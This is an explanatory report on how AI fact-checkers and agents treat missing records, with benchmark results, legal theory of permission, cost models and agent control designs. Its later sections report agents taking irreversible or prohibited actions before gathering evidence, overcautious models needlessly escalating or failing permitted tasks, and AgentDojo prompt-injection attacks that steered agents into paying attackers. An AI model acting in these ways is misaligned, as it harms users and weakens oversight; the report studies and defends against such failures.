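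A new record needs checking against its source. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), a paper on the notes that AI agents keep for themselves, points out that filters for relevance, novelty and recency can't catch a wrong graduation year, because the wrong year is as relevant, new and recent as the right one. Comparing the record with the original text can catch the error.

Corrections also have to reach any records based on the mistake. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how agents reuse errors from their stored notes when they write new ones, so deleting the original note may not be enough. Saving the source of every record makes the repeated errors easier to find.

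Some repairs are easy to automate. The system in *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) logs recurring faults in model-written pages and turns each into a rule for writing later pages, such as checking that a link's target exists. Ordinary code repairs broken links and missing sections, while a language model handles unsupported facts and contradictions. Factual repairs still need a reliable source, because without one the model could repeat its own mistake.

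In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on using AI and automation in the NVD (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Severity scoring may not be the easiest place to start, because the Office of Inspector General also tried an AI model on that task and found it about as inconsistent as its specialists.

Even with human review, model-written drafts could save money. If reviewing a draft against its source costs $1 and three-quarters of drafts are true, each true record costs about $1.33. That is less than the $2 to $6 that Paulheim estimated for writing a statement by hand, but more than 9,000 times the cost of generating one with GPT-4.1.

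## Whether language models treat missing information correctly

Even a complete and current database is of little use if the checker draws the wrong conclusion from a lookup result. In many checkers, a language model interprets that result. Saeed and Razniewski, for example, had to forbid their model judge from calling a claim refuted just because the evidence did not mention it.

Ordinary software applies the same default rule whenever a search finds no match, but a language model may treat one empty result as proof of absence and the next as inconclusive. If the model gives a firm "no" when the evidence is inconclusive, it may cause a false alarm with an allow-list or a false approval with a deny-list. If it returns "unknown" when complete records already settle the question, a person may have to review the case unnecessarily.

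### The same facts with different coverage

Min and colleagues, who proposed the scope test described earlier, measured both errors with a question set called CROWN-QA. Its main part has 2,500 matched pairs about invented student records, grant rules, medical contraindications, legal rules and conference papers. Both versions of a pair contain the same question and facts, and the facts don't support a "yes". In one version the evidence is complete for the question, so the right answer is "no". In the other it is partial, or complete only for a different scope, so the right answer is "unknown".

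One pair resembles the earlier MLConf example, except that neither version states outright whether its list of titles is complete. The titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings in one version and from a "highlights digest" in the other.

The table shows how often three models made each error under different instructions. In each cell, the first figure is the share of open questions the model answered "no", and the second is the share of settled questions it answered "unknown".

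| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Scope rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, then a review of the first answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

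When asked the plain question, all three models gave false "no" answers more often than false "unknown" ones. In the earlier example with 98% coverage, 199 real references had no match in the index. If a checker wrongly answered "no" at Haiku's plain-question rate, it would report about 81 of those papers as non-existent. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, it would report about 25.

Some instructions mostly replaced one type of error with the other. Telling Qwen to review its first answer cut its false "no" rate from 27% to 9% but raised its false "unknown" rate from 13% to 42%. The same instruction had the opposite effect on Gemma. A company therefore can't assume that a prompt tuned on one model will work on another.

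Compared with the plain question, the step-by-step instructions raised the share of pairs in which both answers were right from 43% to 68% for Qwen, from 48% to 80% for Haiku and from 23% to 71% for Gemma. Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes errors rather than consistently removing them. That is fair for the last two rows, but it understates how much the step-by-step instructions helped.

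### Partial sources that do not say they are partial

Most of the remaining errors came from sources whose coverage the model had to infer. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both answers right in 95% to 100% of complete–partial pairs where the text stated the coverage outright, but in only 6% to 15% where the type of source merely implied it, as with the master index and the highlights digest. They usually recognised the complete source but also accepted an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary" as complete. Gemma made this mistake every time under five of the study's seven sets of instructions.

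The right answers in these cases come from how the researchers built them, not from human judges. Even if an activity feed happens to be complete, a firm "no" is wrong when its coverage is unclear, because the rule then requires "unknown".

The models also struggled when the text mentioned a complete source without showing that the listed facts came from it. An invented example is a note that a full register of suppliers exists, followed by an extract from a different list. Under the same instructions, the models got both answers right in 33% to 76% of such pairs.

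In another condition, the models had to write down the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence before judging whether one contained the other. When the result was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (45% to 72% of cases, depending on the model). This suggests that the models often misjudge what a list covers before they apply the rule.

Min and colleagues repeated the test with real documents. For conference proceedings, they gave each model the full title indexes of two collections, the full index of only one, or a selection of titles from both. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku answered correctly 100% of the time when it had both full indexes and 98% when it had one, but only 28% when it had a selection. With a selection, Gemma scored 3% and Qwen 67%. But when Qwen had the rule without an instruction to reason, it answered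 "unknown" to every proceedings question, including those it could have answered from the full indexes.

In the drug-label test, models had to say whether a phrase appeared in the label's section on warnings. They received the whole section, one subsection, or the label's "Highlights", which include a notice that they leave out information needed to use the drug safely. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, every model was right at least 85% of the time on each version. Given only the plain question, Haiku answered "no" for about 81% of the Highlights despite the notice.

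A search tool that returns only its best 20 results should therefore label them as partial, and the model reading them should have instructions on what that label means.

### Following a stated rule

Each prompt in ClosureBench, a set of test problems by Belardinelli and colleagues, names the kinds of record that are complete and explains how to treat missing facts, so the model does not have to infer coverage. They wrote 320 scenarios, including the earlier one about whether Service F may go into production, and posed each under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world rules, for a total of 960 problems.

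The facts alone settle the answer in 128 of the scenarios, while the answer depends on the rule in the other 192. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because a program that always answered "unknown" about missing facts would get 672 of the 960 problems (70%) right without ever adjusting to the rule. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the 192 scenarios a model got right under all three rules.

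| Model | Overall accuracy | Rule-dependent scenarios right under all three rules | Local rule, relevant records complete | Needless requests for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 18% | 5% | 46% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 28% | 32% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 69% | 50% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% | 57% | 23% |
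| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99% | 99.7% | 0% |

The fourth column covers cases where the prompt declares the relevant records complete, so a fact missing from them is false. Models often answered "unknown" instead of "false". In the Service F example, the typical wrong answer leaves open whether F may deploy.

The last column comes from a version in which the model chooses an action. The model should approve if the claim is true, deny if it is false and ask for more information if it is unknown. Four of the six models asked for more information in 21% to 39% of the cases where complete records justified a denial, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%. At a rate of 22%, a checker handling 1,000 payments that a complete list rules out would send about 220 to reviewers. If each review costs $10, as in the earlier example, these unnecessary reviews would cost $2,200.

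The same models could make the opposite error when there were two sources, one complete for certain kinds of record and the other incomplete. In 30% of the relevant cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly judged a claim false because it was missing from the incomplete source. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this, but in 14% of the relevant cases it failed to conclude that a claim was false when it was missing from the complete source.

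Some models also made mistakes when the stated coverage changed during a conversation. In one test, the prompt first listed every kind of record as complete, then replaced this with a shorter list. When the shorter list still covered the question, the answer should have stayed "false", but Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" 97% of the time and Mistral Small 79%. A checker that handles many lookups in one conversation could reduce this risk by starting a new conversation for each lookup and restating the coverage.

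Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect results make it unlikely that the problems are unclear or mislabelled. Maverick, from 2025, is older than several models it beat, so following these rules does not seem to depend simply on general ability. The problems come from templates and spell out the logic in much more detail than an ordinary search result would, so even Maverick may not do as well in practice.

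### Checking only the most prominent condition

A model can also reach a wrong verdict by leaving part of a claim unchecked. Suppose a trial report lists side effects in 12 of 40 patients on a drug and 6 of 20 on a placebo. An AI system writes that 12 patients on the drug had side effects, a higher rate than on the placebo. A checker can easily confirm the 12, but it has to combine all four numbers to notice that both rates are 30% and the comparison is wrong.

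Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested whether models accept claims that the evidence doesn't fully support. They wanted checkers to follow a closed-world standard, accepting a claim only if the evidence supports every condition in it. Existing tests can't show whether a model does this, because their false claims usually change one obvious detail, such as a number, and a model that checks only the most prominent condition will catch those.

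The researchers started with true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, a language model mapped the basic facts in the evidence, the relationships between those facts, and the conclusions that followed. It then corrupted one relationship or conclusion and left the basic facts unchanged. One researcher checked the 685 resulting claims and kept 583.

All eight commercial models in the study caught fewer of these claims than ordinary false ones. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's detection rate fell from 87% to 61%. GPT-5.4 did better, losing 2 to 5 percentage points on each kind of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also caught most of the false chart claims (83%), but it accepted only 53% of the true ones, so some of its success came from rejecting many claims, whether true or false.

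In these claims, the evidence contradicts the faulty condition, so no information is missing. But the effect is similar to allowing an output when a database search finds no match, because a condition the model has not checked counts as satisfied.

Liu and colleagues argue that the cause is limited reasoning rather than a poor choice of strategy. Giving the models the relevant basic facts did not consistently help, so finding the facts was probably not the main difficulty. Adding the relationships between the facts helped somewhat. Adding the conclusions as well brought the models close to perfect scores on trials and tables, but by then they only had to spot where the claim differed from a conclusion they were given.

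Tests with different prompts gave similar evidence. Telling Gemini to reject anything without full support made it catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Permissive instructions did the reverse. On a plot of true claims accepted against false claims accepted, Gemini's results under these prompts fell on the same curve as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The two models thus seemed to differ in strictness rather than in how well they could tell true claims from false ones. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on such claims also only made it reject more of them.

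This is good evidence that prompts alone will not fix the problem, but it does not show that all models share one limit. On charts, GPT-5-mini accepted slightly more true claims than Gemini 3.0 Flash (78% against 76%) and rejected more of the new false ones (73% against 61%). The two models therefore differ in more than strictness, because a model that was only stricter would also have accepted fewer true claims.

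### Why the errors differ

CROWN-QA mostly found false "no" answers, while ClosureBench mostly found false "unknown" ones. The most likely reason is that CROWN-QA's models had to infer coverage, and they tended to assume a list was complete. ClosureBench's models were given the coverage but often failed to apply it. They may have treated F's permission as unknown because its approval was missing, even though the list of permissions was complete.

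The response format may also matter. In ClosureBench, models were asked to give an answer and then a rationale. In CROWN-QA, step-by-step reasoning before the answer reduced false "unknown" answers for Qwen and Haiku. The two studies had no models in common, so differences between models could also explain part of the contrast.

Models make different errors in ordinary fact-checking. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 34% of the scientific claims that the evidence supported. Mistral was more likely to accept claims wrongly, labelling 57 of 152 contradicted claims as supported, compared with 2 for Qwen3. Errors also vary with the material being checked. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that models called too many claims refuted on one set of problems, but answered "not enough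 information" too often on social-media posts about climate, which use different words from the scientific papers they were checked against.

Running two checkers and treating every disagreement as "not enough evidence" can leave many claims undecided when there is enough evidence to decide them. The hybrid retrieval study applied this rule by pairing each language model with a classifier trained to compare two texts. The pairs gave that verdict for 64% to 72% of claims, although it was correct for only about 50% of all claims.

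### Have stronger models been tested?

CROWN-QA covered only small or inexpensive models, and ClosureBench included none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The strongest model in Liu and colleagues' study was GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. No one seems to have published results on any of the three tests for the leading models of late 2026.

The nearest evidence comes from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra alongside 36 earlier models. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Two reservations match the name, and cancelling is irreversible, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The researchers varied how much the search revealed about the second reservation. The table shows how often agents acted without asking in 16 such tasks.

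| What the search reveals | Earlier models, average | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match, with no sign of others | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were much better at heeding a warning in the result, but they often went ahead despite a warning in the tool's description. Without any warning, they could hardly have known to ask. Zhao and colleagues support this point with a version of the earlier two-worlds argument.

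This study tests whether an agent acts on a partial result, which differs slightly from whether it draws a false "no" from one. But both errors involve treating a partial result as complete, so the newest models would probably also do better on CROWN-QA when the evidence is labelled as partial. The results give less reason to expect an improvement when the model has to infer that the evidence is partial from a phrase such as "highlights digest".

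Other tests show that recent models still act too early. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, which they should do only after confirming that the charge is a duplicate. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted in the single-action tasks, 39% to 50% of the time they had not yet gathered all the required evidence. In another test, with 43 tasks and three other models, the researchers made a decisive record unavailable, and the agents still acted in about half the cases. Warning the agents that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect.

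Cautious models can also fail to complete permitted tasks. In *EpiSEM-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed safety-relevant facts, such as a manager's payment limit, from what agents could see. GPT-6-Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, then took a prohibited action at least once in 21% of tasks, up from 3% with all the facts. But even with all the facts, it completed only 51% of the permitted tasks. A tool that supplied missing facts on request brought the share of tasks with a prohibited action back to 3%. The researchers warn that larger models may behave differently.

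A justified "no" also depends on where the model has looked. *GroundEval* (2026) tests this with questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" passes only if it searched the places where such a report should be.

Much of this problem can be fixed in the search tools. Zhao and colleagues sampled tools that connect AI agents to software and data, and found that about two in five of those that limit their results did not indicate that more records existed. They suggest a standard field that marks a result as partial. The newest models already respond well to such signals, and ordinary software could also read the field and rule out a firm "no" before any model sees the result.

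## Permit, refuse or escalate: choosing a default for missing records

A checker that correctly labels a payment or a citation "unknown" still has to permit, refuse or escalate it. Long before AI, lawyers and computer-security engineers were arguing about whether to permit or refuse by default, and their reasons apply to reference databases too.

### Two traditions

In criminal law, people may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (Navarro, 2024) points out that Article 19 of Argentina's constitution makes this rule explicit. One reason for the rule is fairness, since people can find out beforehand what a court might punish. Another is that it works without a list of every possible kind of act. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright argued in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), that nobody can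 make such a list, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change.

Computer security usually does the opposite, and a program refuses every request that no rule permits. Engineers call this principle fail-safe defaults, and E. Glaser suggested it in 1965. A large system will have some files and accounts that nobody has thought about properly, and refusing access to those is safer. Mistakes are also easier to find, because people complain about wrongful refusals but seldom about wrongful approvals.

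Both arguments start from the fact that rule-makers cannot foresee everything, but they reach opposite conclusions. Criminal law covers everything people do, most of it harmless, so refusing by default would be intolerable. A computer system protects a limited set of things, and its owner can reasonably expect to name the people who need access to them.

### "No rule forbids it" and "a rule permits it"

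Suppose a company's rules say that its payment agent may pay approved suppliers and must not pay anyone under sanctions. The agent proposes to pay Dunn, the firm from the earlier example that has applied for approval but does not have it. The rules neither permit nor forbid this payment.

Von Wright called an act weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. An act is strongly permitted if it is also subject to a rule, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. He did not count weak permissions as rules. Paying Arden, an approved supplier, is strongly permitted, while paying Dunn is only weakly permitted.

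The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin emphasised this distinction in *Normative Systems* (1971), which argues that the law can have gaps. Navarro criticises Joseph Raz's version of the opposing argument, that gaps are impossible because whatever the law does not forbid is permitted. If "permitted" only means "not forbidden", this principle is true by definition and settles no dispute. If "permitted" means that someone has authorised the act, the principle is a real rule that somebody has to enact, as Argentina did.

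Other branches of law often have no such rule. Navarro quotes Arend Soeteman's point that a civil judge need not refuse compensation just because no law had specifically forbidden the harmful act in advance. Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap*, accepts that Alchourrón and Bulygin showed that the principle cannot prove every legal system complete. But Barca also describes later work by Ruiz Manero and Bayón that defends a reinterpreted version of the principle.

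A deny-list can have two kinds of gap. The list may lack a prohibition that the authority has issued, or the authority may never have considered the case. A statement that the list is complete rules out only the first. If a payee is not on a government's complete, up-to-date sanctions list, the government has not sanctioned that payee, but it has not cleared the payee either. A checker's log should therefore distinguish "no rule forbids this" from "a rule permits this", because only the second shows that someone made a decision.

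According to *Varieties of permission and judicial discretion*, Bulygin held that judges have discretion when they reach a gap in the law. A reviewer handling the Dunn payment is in a similar position. Searching the rules again won't help, so the reviewer needs the authority to make a new decision.

A default that refuses whatever no rule permits can contradict itself. Suppose no rule permits an agent to renew an insurance policy that expires tonight, and no rule permits it to let the policy lapse. If the default covers omissions as well as acts, it forbids both, although one of them must happen. Von Wright noted that the default avoids this contradiction if it covers only acts, so that doing nothing is always allowed. A checker that blocks unmatched actions works this way. It treats doing nothing as the safe choice, which may be wrong when a lapse would leave a company uninsured.

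### The cost of each default

Let p be the probability that an unmatched item is bad, A the cost of permitting a bad item, B the cost of refusing a good one, and r the cost of a review that always gives the right answer. The average costs per unmatched item are

- permit: p × A
- refuse: (1 − p) × B
- review: r

The value of p depends on coverage and the error rate, as calculated earlier. Suppose p = 0.2, the share of fabricated references among no-match results when an index had 98% coverage. If A = 100, B = 10 and r = 3, the expected loss is 20 for permitting, 8 for refusing and 3 for reviewing, so review has the lowest expected loss. The table shows how this changes with p.

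| Probability that the item is bad | Permit | Refuse | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 3 | Permit |
| 20% | 20 | 8 | 3 | Review |
| 80% | 80 | 2 | 3 | Refuse |

Permitting is cheapest when p is below r/A, here 3%, and refusing is cheapest when p is above 1 − r/B, here 70%. Review is cheapest in between. If no reviewer is available, the switch from permitting to refusing comes at

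p = B / (A + B)

which is about 9%. Review is never the cheapest option if it costs more than AB/(A + B), or about 9.1 in this example.

These formulas help explain why different defaults suit different lists. Searching an allow-list removes good items, so the unmatched items are worse than average, while searching a deny-list removes bad items, so the unmatched items are better than average. In the earlier deny-list example, only 1 of 9,951 unmatched payments went to a barred recipient. With the same costs as above, permitting an unmatched payment costs about 0.01 on average, and refusing it costs almost 10. Reviewing every unmatched payment would be worthwhile only if a payment to a barred recipient cost at least about 30,000.

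The formulas have two weaknesses. They treat one loss of 100,000 as no worse than a thousand losses of 100, although the single loss might bankrupt a small company. Their results also depend on whose losses are counted. If a conference rejects an honest paper because one of its references is missing from the index, the author suffers most of the harm. Organisers who count only a tenth of B would start refusing at a p of about 1% instead of 9%.

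### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers get some cases wrong. If they approve a share u of the bad items and reject a share w of the good ones, review costs

r + p × u × A + (1 − p) × w × B

With u = 10% and w = 5%, the cost in the example rises from 3 to 3 + 2 + 0.4 = 5.4, still less than the 8 for refusing. If reviewers approve more than 23% of the bad items, refusing everything has a lower cost. If they approve everything, the cost rises to 23, which is higher than the cost of permitting everything without review.

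Reviewers are more likely to approve requests without reading them when they have too many to review. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for controlling AI agents, notes that agents can take hundreds of actions a minute and cites earlier research in which overloaded reviewers approved requests as a formality. If an agent takes 300 legitimate actions a minute and the allow-list covers 98% of them, six a minute will have no match, and a single reviewer will have ten seconds for each.

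Suppose a company has 1,000 unmatched items a day, 200 of them bad, and its reviewers have time to check 400 properly. Those reviews cost 1,200. If the company refuses the other 600 items at an average cost of 8 each, the day's total cost is 6,000. If the reviewers instead rush through all 1,000 in the same time and miss half of the bad ones, the total is at least 11,200, which is more than the 8,000 it would cost to refuse everything.

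Escalation therefore needs its own default for cases that nobody reviews in time. The company should also choose which cases to escalate. An accurate review saves the difference between r and the cost of permitting or refusing, whichever is lower. That saving is 5 at p = 20% but only 1 at p = 60%, where refusing costs 4. Reviews save the most near the point where permitting and refusing cost the same, which here is about p = 9%.

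Under Errico's specification, a deferred action keeps its place relative to other operations, so one unanswered question could delay the rest of a task. The value of r should include this delay as well as the reviewer's pay.

### How systems encode the default

XACML, a standard language for writing access rules, distinguishes the lack of a rule from a refusal. A request can produce four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no rule applies, and Indeterminate if evaluation fails, for example because of a missing value or a failed connection. NotApplicable corresponds to a no-match result.

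Several rules can apply to one request, so XACML also has combining algorithms, which merge their results into one. Suppose one rule permits payments to approved suppliers and another denies payments to people under sanctions. Neither rule applies to a payment to Dunn. The "deny-overrides" algorithm, under which any Deny beats any Permit, returns NotApplicable, so the program that enforces the decision has to choose whether to allow the payment. "Deny-unless-permit" returns Deny, and "permit-unless-deny" returns Permit.

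The last two algorithms also hide errors. If the sanctions rule fails because its database is offline, "permit-unless-deny" still returns Permit. A company that chose it because most people are not under sanctions might not realise that it also clears every payment during an outage.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for controlling AI agents in companies that denies any request matching no rule. Rules can allow an action, deny it or require human approval, so a request reaches a person only if a rule sends it there.

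A company could try to change this by adding a general rule that requires approval for everything. Whether that works depends on how conflicts between rules are resolved. In one part of the paper, rules are compared by priority first, and the order Deny, Approve, Allow is used only to break ties. A low-priority approval rule would then apply only to actions that no other rule covers. Another part of the paper gives the same order without mentioning priority. Taken literally, that would send every otherwise allowed action to a person for approval.

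A broad permission can also undo the default refusal. In Raghav and colleagues' language, a rule that names no user may apply to all users, and an asterisk stands for every resource. If a company allows its agents to run any command on any machine, every command matches that rule and the default refusal never applies. Safety then depends on other rules, such as one that denies commands containing known threats. The paper's sample list of threats includes "rm -rf /" and "wipefs -a" but not "dd", which can overwrite a disk. The design lets a language model look for threats missing from the list, but the company still relies on the list or the model to recognise danger, which default refusal was supposed to make unnecessary.

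Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Response*, took the opposite approach in a customer-service router for financial institutions. A language model proposes a service and, where needed, a product, and ordinary code then decides whether the request may proceed. The code checks its rules in order of priority. The main rules stop a request when, for example, the customer's identity is unverified or the service is unavailable. The last rule has no conditions and allows every remaining request. If someone deletes that rule, the program reports an error instead of silently choosing a default.

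The default is a named rule, so an auditor can see in the log when a request went through on that basis, find the rule's version and ask who approved it. In von Wright's terms, a written rule that permits everything not forbidden closes the system, so every remaining request has a strong permission. But nobody has considered those requests individually, and naming the rule does not make them safer.

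The log is also less informative than it could be. In the system described by Cao and colleagues, all the other rules stop requests, so the default rule lets through both the ordinary requests the designers expected and the strange ones nobody foresaw. Of their 600 test cases, 262 depend on it. A company could write explicit permissions for the ordinary requests and keep the default for the rest. Requests that reached the default would then be unusual, and someone could review a sample each week.

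A bad default is hard to detect by testing. Cao and colleagues' router never let through a request that it should have stopped in the 166 relevant cases, but the test used the router's own rules to determine the correct answers. If the designers had forgotten to include a prohibition, the test would have counted the resulting permission as correct.

### Objections to refusing

The main objection to refusing by default is that it stops useful work. Errico gives the example of an agent that tries to delete database records because the user asked it to clean up yesterday's test data. The deletion looks dangerous without that context, but blocking it would annoy the user without protecting anything.

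People who meet too many refusals may also bypass the checker, for instance by paying a supplier by hand or giving the agent an administrator's password. If this happens for a quarter of the refused items in the cost example, refusing costs 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11 instead of 8. That is still less than the cost of permitting everything, but it leaves out a further loss, because people who stop using the checker also miss its warnings about items that really are on a deny-list.

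This objection is strongest where coverage is low, because most refusals are then mistakes. It weakens if each complaint leads to a new record, because the same supplier will not be refused twice. A checker that refuses by default should therefore improve with use, provided that complaining is easy and somebody updates the list. Otherwise, complaints will still reveal errors, but people will mainly learn to avoid the checker.

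Refusal can also do harm partway through a task. If an agent has moved money out of one account and the checker refuses the transfer into the next, the money is in the wrong place. Checking every step before the agent starts, or giving it a permitted way to undo what it has done, would be safer.

### Objections to permitting

Permitting anything that has no record fails on new cases. People write deny-lists from the dangers they know, so new kinds of attack and new tools have no entry. A long history of correct decisions is little reassurance, because those decisions were about familiar cases.

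The default can also change the value of p. If a checker permits payments to anyone who is not on the list, barred people have a reason to use an unlisted firm or a different spelling of their name. The unmatched payments then include more bad ones than the company would expect from its past figures. This matters much less for citations, since language models don't usually make up papers to get past a particular index.

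A defender of permission can reply that most new things are harmless, and that refusing them all would stop a company from trying a new supplier or an author from citing last month's research. This reply is good when p is low and mistakes do little harm, but poor when a single mistake could do great harm, because there may be no past cases from which to estimate p.

### Mixed defaults

A checker can use different defaults for different checks. Cao and colleagues' router permits a request when no rule stops it, but it does not accept a product that is missing from its register. If the service needs a product and the model cannot tell which one the customer means, the router asks. If the model's output is malformed, the model gets one attempt to correct the format, and the router stops the request if that fails. It makes sense to be stricter about missing products than missing rules because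 an institution can keep a complete register of its products but cannot list every reason to stop a request.

Errico's specification varies the response by type of action. It blocks a few actions, such as erasing a production database, whatever the reason given. It blocks some others unless the user's request clearly explains them, as with the test data. It defers those it cannot assess, such as an agent changing passwords outside the usual maintenance period. It also distinguishes reversible effects, such as a deletion with a recovery option, from irreversible ones, such as a sent email or a bank transfer.

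Reversibility matters because it lowers A. Suppose someone notices a share q of the bad actions in time and undoing each one costs 5, while the others cost the full 100. The average cost of permitting a bad action is then

5q + 100(1 − q)

If q is 95%, this comes to 9.75. With p still at 0.2, permitting costs 1.95 per unmatched action, which is less than the 3 for a review. If q is only 50%, permitting costs 10.5, and review is cheapest again. In this example, permitting first and checking later makes sense only if people catch at least about nine in ten of the bad actions in time to recover from them.

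The table suggests defaults for some unmatched items, based on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could repair it.

| Unmatched item | Result if it is bad | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in an early draft | The author can still remove it | Permit, with a visible warning |
| Citation in the final version | Readers may rely on it and repeat it | Escalate |
| Deletion of a file that the agent can restore for 30 days | Someone can restore the file, if they notice | Permit and log |
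| Large payment to a firm without approval | The money may be impossible to recover | Escalate, and hold the payment in the meantime |
| Deletion of a customer database with no backup | The data is gone for good | Refuse until someone writes a rule |

Some actions are harder to reverse than they look because, as Errico notes, they set off changes in connected systems. Restoring a deleted customer record is quick, but it does not recall the account-closure letter that another program sent when the record was deleted.

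Mixed defaults also depend on a second list, which sorts actions by severity and reversibility and will have gaps too. When a company connects its agent to a new tool, nobody may have classified the tool's actions. It is sensible to treat them as irreversible until someone has checked them, because new tools are few enough for people to review each one.

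## Evidence from compliance checking

Sensible defaults limit the harm from missing rules and records, but a company also needs to know how often rules and records are missing. Several recent studies give figures for AI agents, almost all from benchmarks in which agents do invented tasks in simulated banks, shops and offices. One study uses real security incidents, but analysts had already closed them and the models only drafted plans. None of the error rates below comes from an AI system in live use.

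### Permission that never reached the allow-list

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes that companies back promises about their agents with money. A company might promise that its agent will email only the people on a list. The agent's software records every tool call, such as sending an email or making a payment. If a user files a claim, ordinary code compares the record with the promise, and a violation triggers a payment to the user.

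The researchers tried these checks on recorded runs from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers hide instructions in the material the agents read. In τ³-bench, agents serve airline and shop customers, and in ClawsBench, they manage email, files and chat. An AgentDojo run counted as a violation if the attack succeeded. For the other two benchmarks, three language models voted on whether each run broke the benchmark's policy.

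The checks raised a false alarm in 22 of the 298 runs without a violation, or 7.4%.

| Cause of the false alarm | Benchmark | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The user authorised a recipient only in free text | AgentDojo | 15 |
| The agent made the same request more than three times | ClawsBench | 3 |
| The agent shared a file without opening it, though the user had named the file | ClawsBench | 1 |
| The agent verified two chat channels by a method the check did not accept | ClawsBench | 1 |
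| Permission to post on a website may not have covered one of its pages | AgentDojo | 1 |
| The policy did not cover checked bags after a move to a cheaper cabin | τ³-bench | 1 |

The 15 runs in the first row reflect a coverage problem. AgentDojo's allow-lists contained only addresses and accounts from structured fields in the simulated accounts. In one task, the user asks the agent to email hotel details to their wife and includes her address in the request. The check flags the email because her address is not in any of those fields, even though the user authorised her as a recipient.

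Two of the 15 alarms were partly justified. In one run the agent also sent money to an account called "UNKNOWN_IBAN", and in another it invited an address it had made up. Both counted as false alarms because no attack had succeeded.

The other seven came from unclear rules. For example, the limit on identical requests is meant to stop agents stuck in a loop, but it also flagged an agent that reread a document several times around one edit. Two people reviewed 30 ClawsBench runs and found five violations, only one of which the models had identified by vote. The reviewers also counted one of the repeated-request runs as a real violation, so some of the seven alarms may be correct.

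Missing records caused false approvals too. The checks caught 451 of 709 runs with violations (64%), but only 18% of those in τ³-bench. Agents there usually asked for the customer's consent in conversation, which left no record for the code to read. When the researchers added a step that recorded the customer's approval of the exact action, the share caught in τ³-bench rose to 60%, and false alarms there stayed at one in 53 runs. They didn't make this change in AgentDojo, but a form for users to confirm new recipients would probably prevent most of the 15 false alarms.

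### Recipients that an agent finds by reading

A checker can also fill the gap by treating anyone the user names in a message as permitted. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) took this approach in *NOMOS*, using a compiler that turns a written policy into rules, which ordinary code then applies to each tool call. AgentDojo's bank has no written policy, so they wrote one that allowed payments to anyone named by the user or listed in the transaction history.

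With the rules, none of the 288 attempted attacks on the bank reached its goal, compared with 46.5% without them. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79% to 71%, but with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance. Two of the three refusals in those tasks blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Success fell from 90% to 14% in AgentDojo's chat tasks, where agents often have to contact people or channels they discover by reading.

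Adding everything in the documents to the allow-list would end these refusals, but it would also allow attackers' account numbers, which arrive in documents too. The user can often tell a genuine bill from a forged one, which the list can't do, so this is a good case for escalating to the user.

The check can allow a payment the user did not want if the recipient is on the allow-list. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the attacker's text prompted the agent to pay someone in the transaction history, and the check let the payment through. With another model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250 of simulated money. Yu and colleagues suggest that the rule would have to tie each payment to a request for that payment, but they have not tested this.

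### Rules lost between the policy and the checker

With the same compiler, rules can go missing before any check takes place. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes candidate rules, and ordinary code then merges, repairs or rejects them. This process reduced 79 candidates to 10 rules for the airline in τ²-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, and 53 candidates to 5 rules for the shop.

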